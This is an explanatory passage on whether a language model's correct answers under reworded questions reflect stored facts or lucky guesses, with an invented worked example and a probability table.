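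A single correct answer among several wrong ones may also be luck. In the invented group of rare facts under the fragility account, the model gets 600 facts right under half of all wordings and does not know 2,100 others. Suppose it now has an independent 10% chance of guessing each unknown fact correctly under each wording. The table shows how likely a fact is to be one of the 600 if the model gets it right under one, two or three of five wordings.

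| Correct answers out of five | Chance that the fact is fragile and not a guess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 92% |

One success in five wordings is much weaker evidence of a stored fact than three successes, even though both count as semantic illusions if the original wording failed. A single success is stronger evidence when the model guesses less often. Researchers can estimate the guessing rate by asking about invented entities, or by checking whether the model repeats the successful answer under new wordings.

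A user who does not know the correct answer cannot count how many of the model's answers are right. She sees only that the model gave "journalist" twice and "politician", "lawyer" and "actor" once each. The most common answer is a reasonable first guess to check, but two out of five is not enough to rely on, and trying more wordings may only show more clearly which answer the model gives most often.
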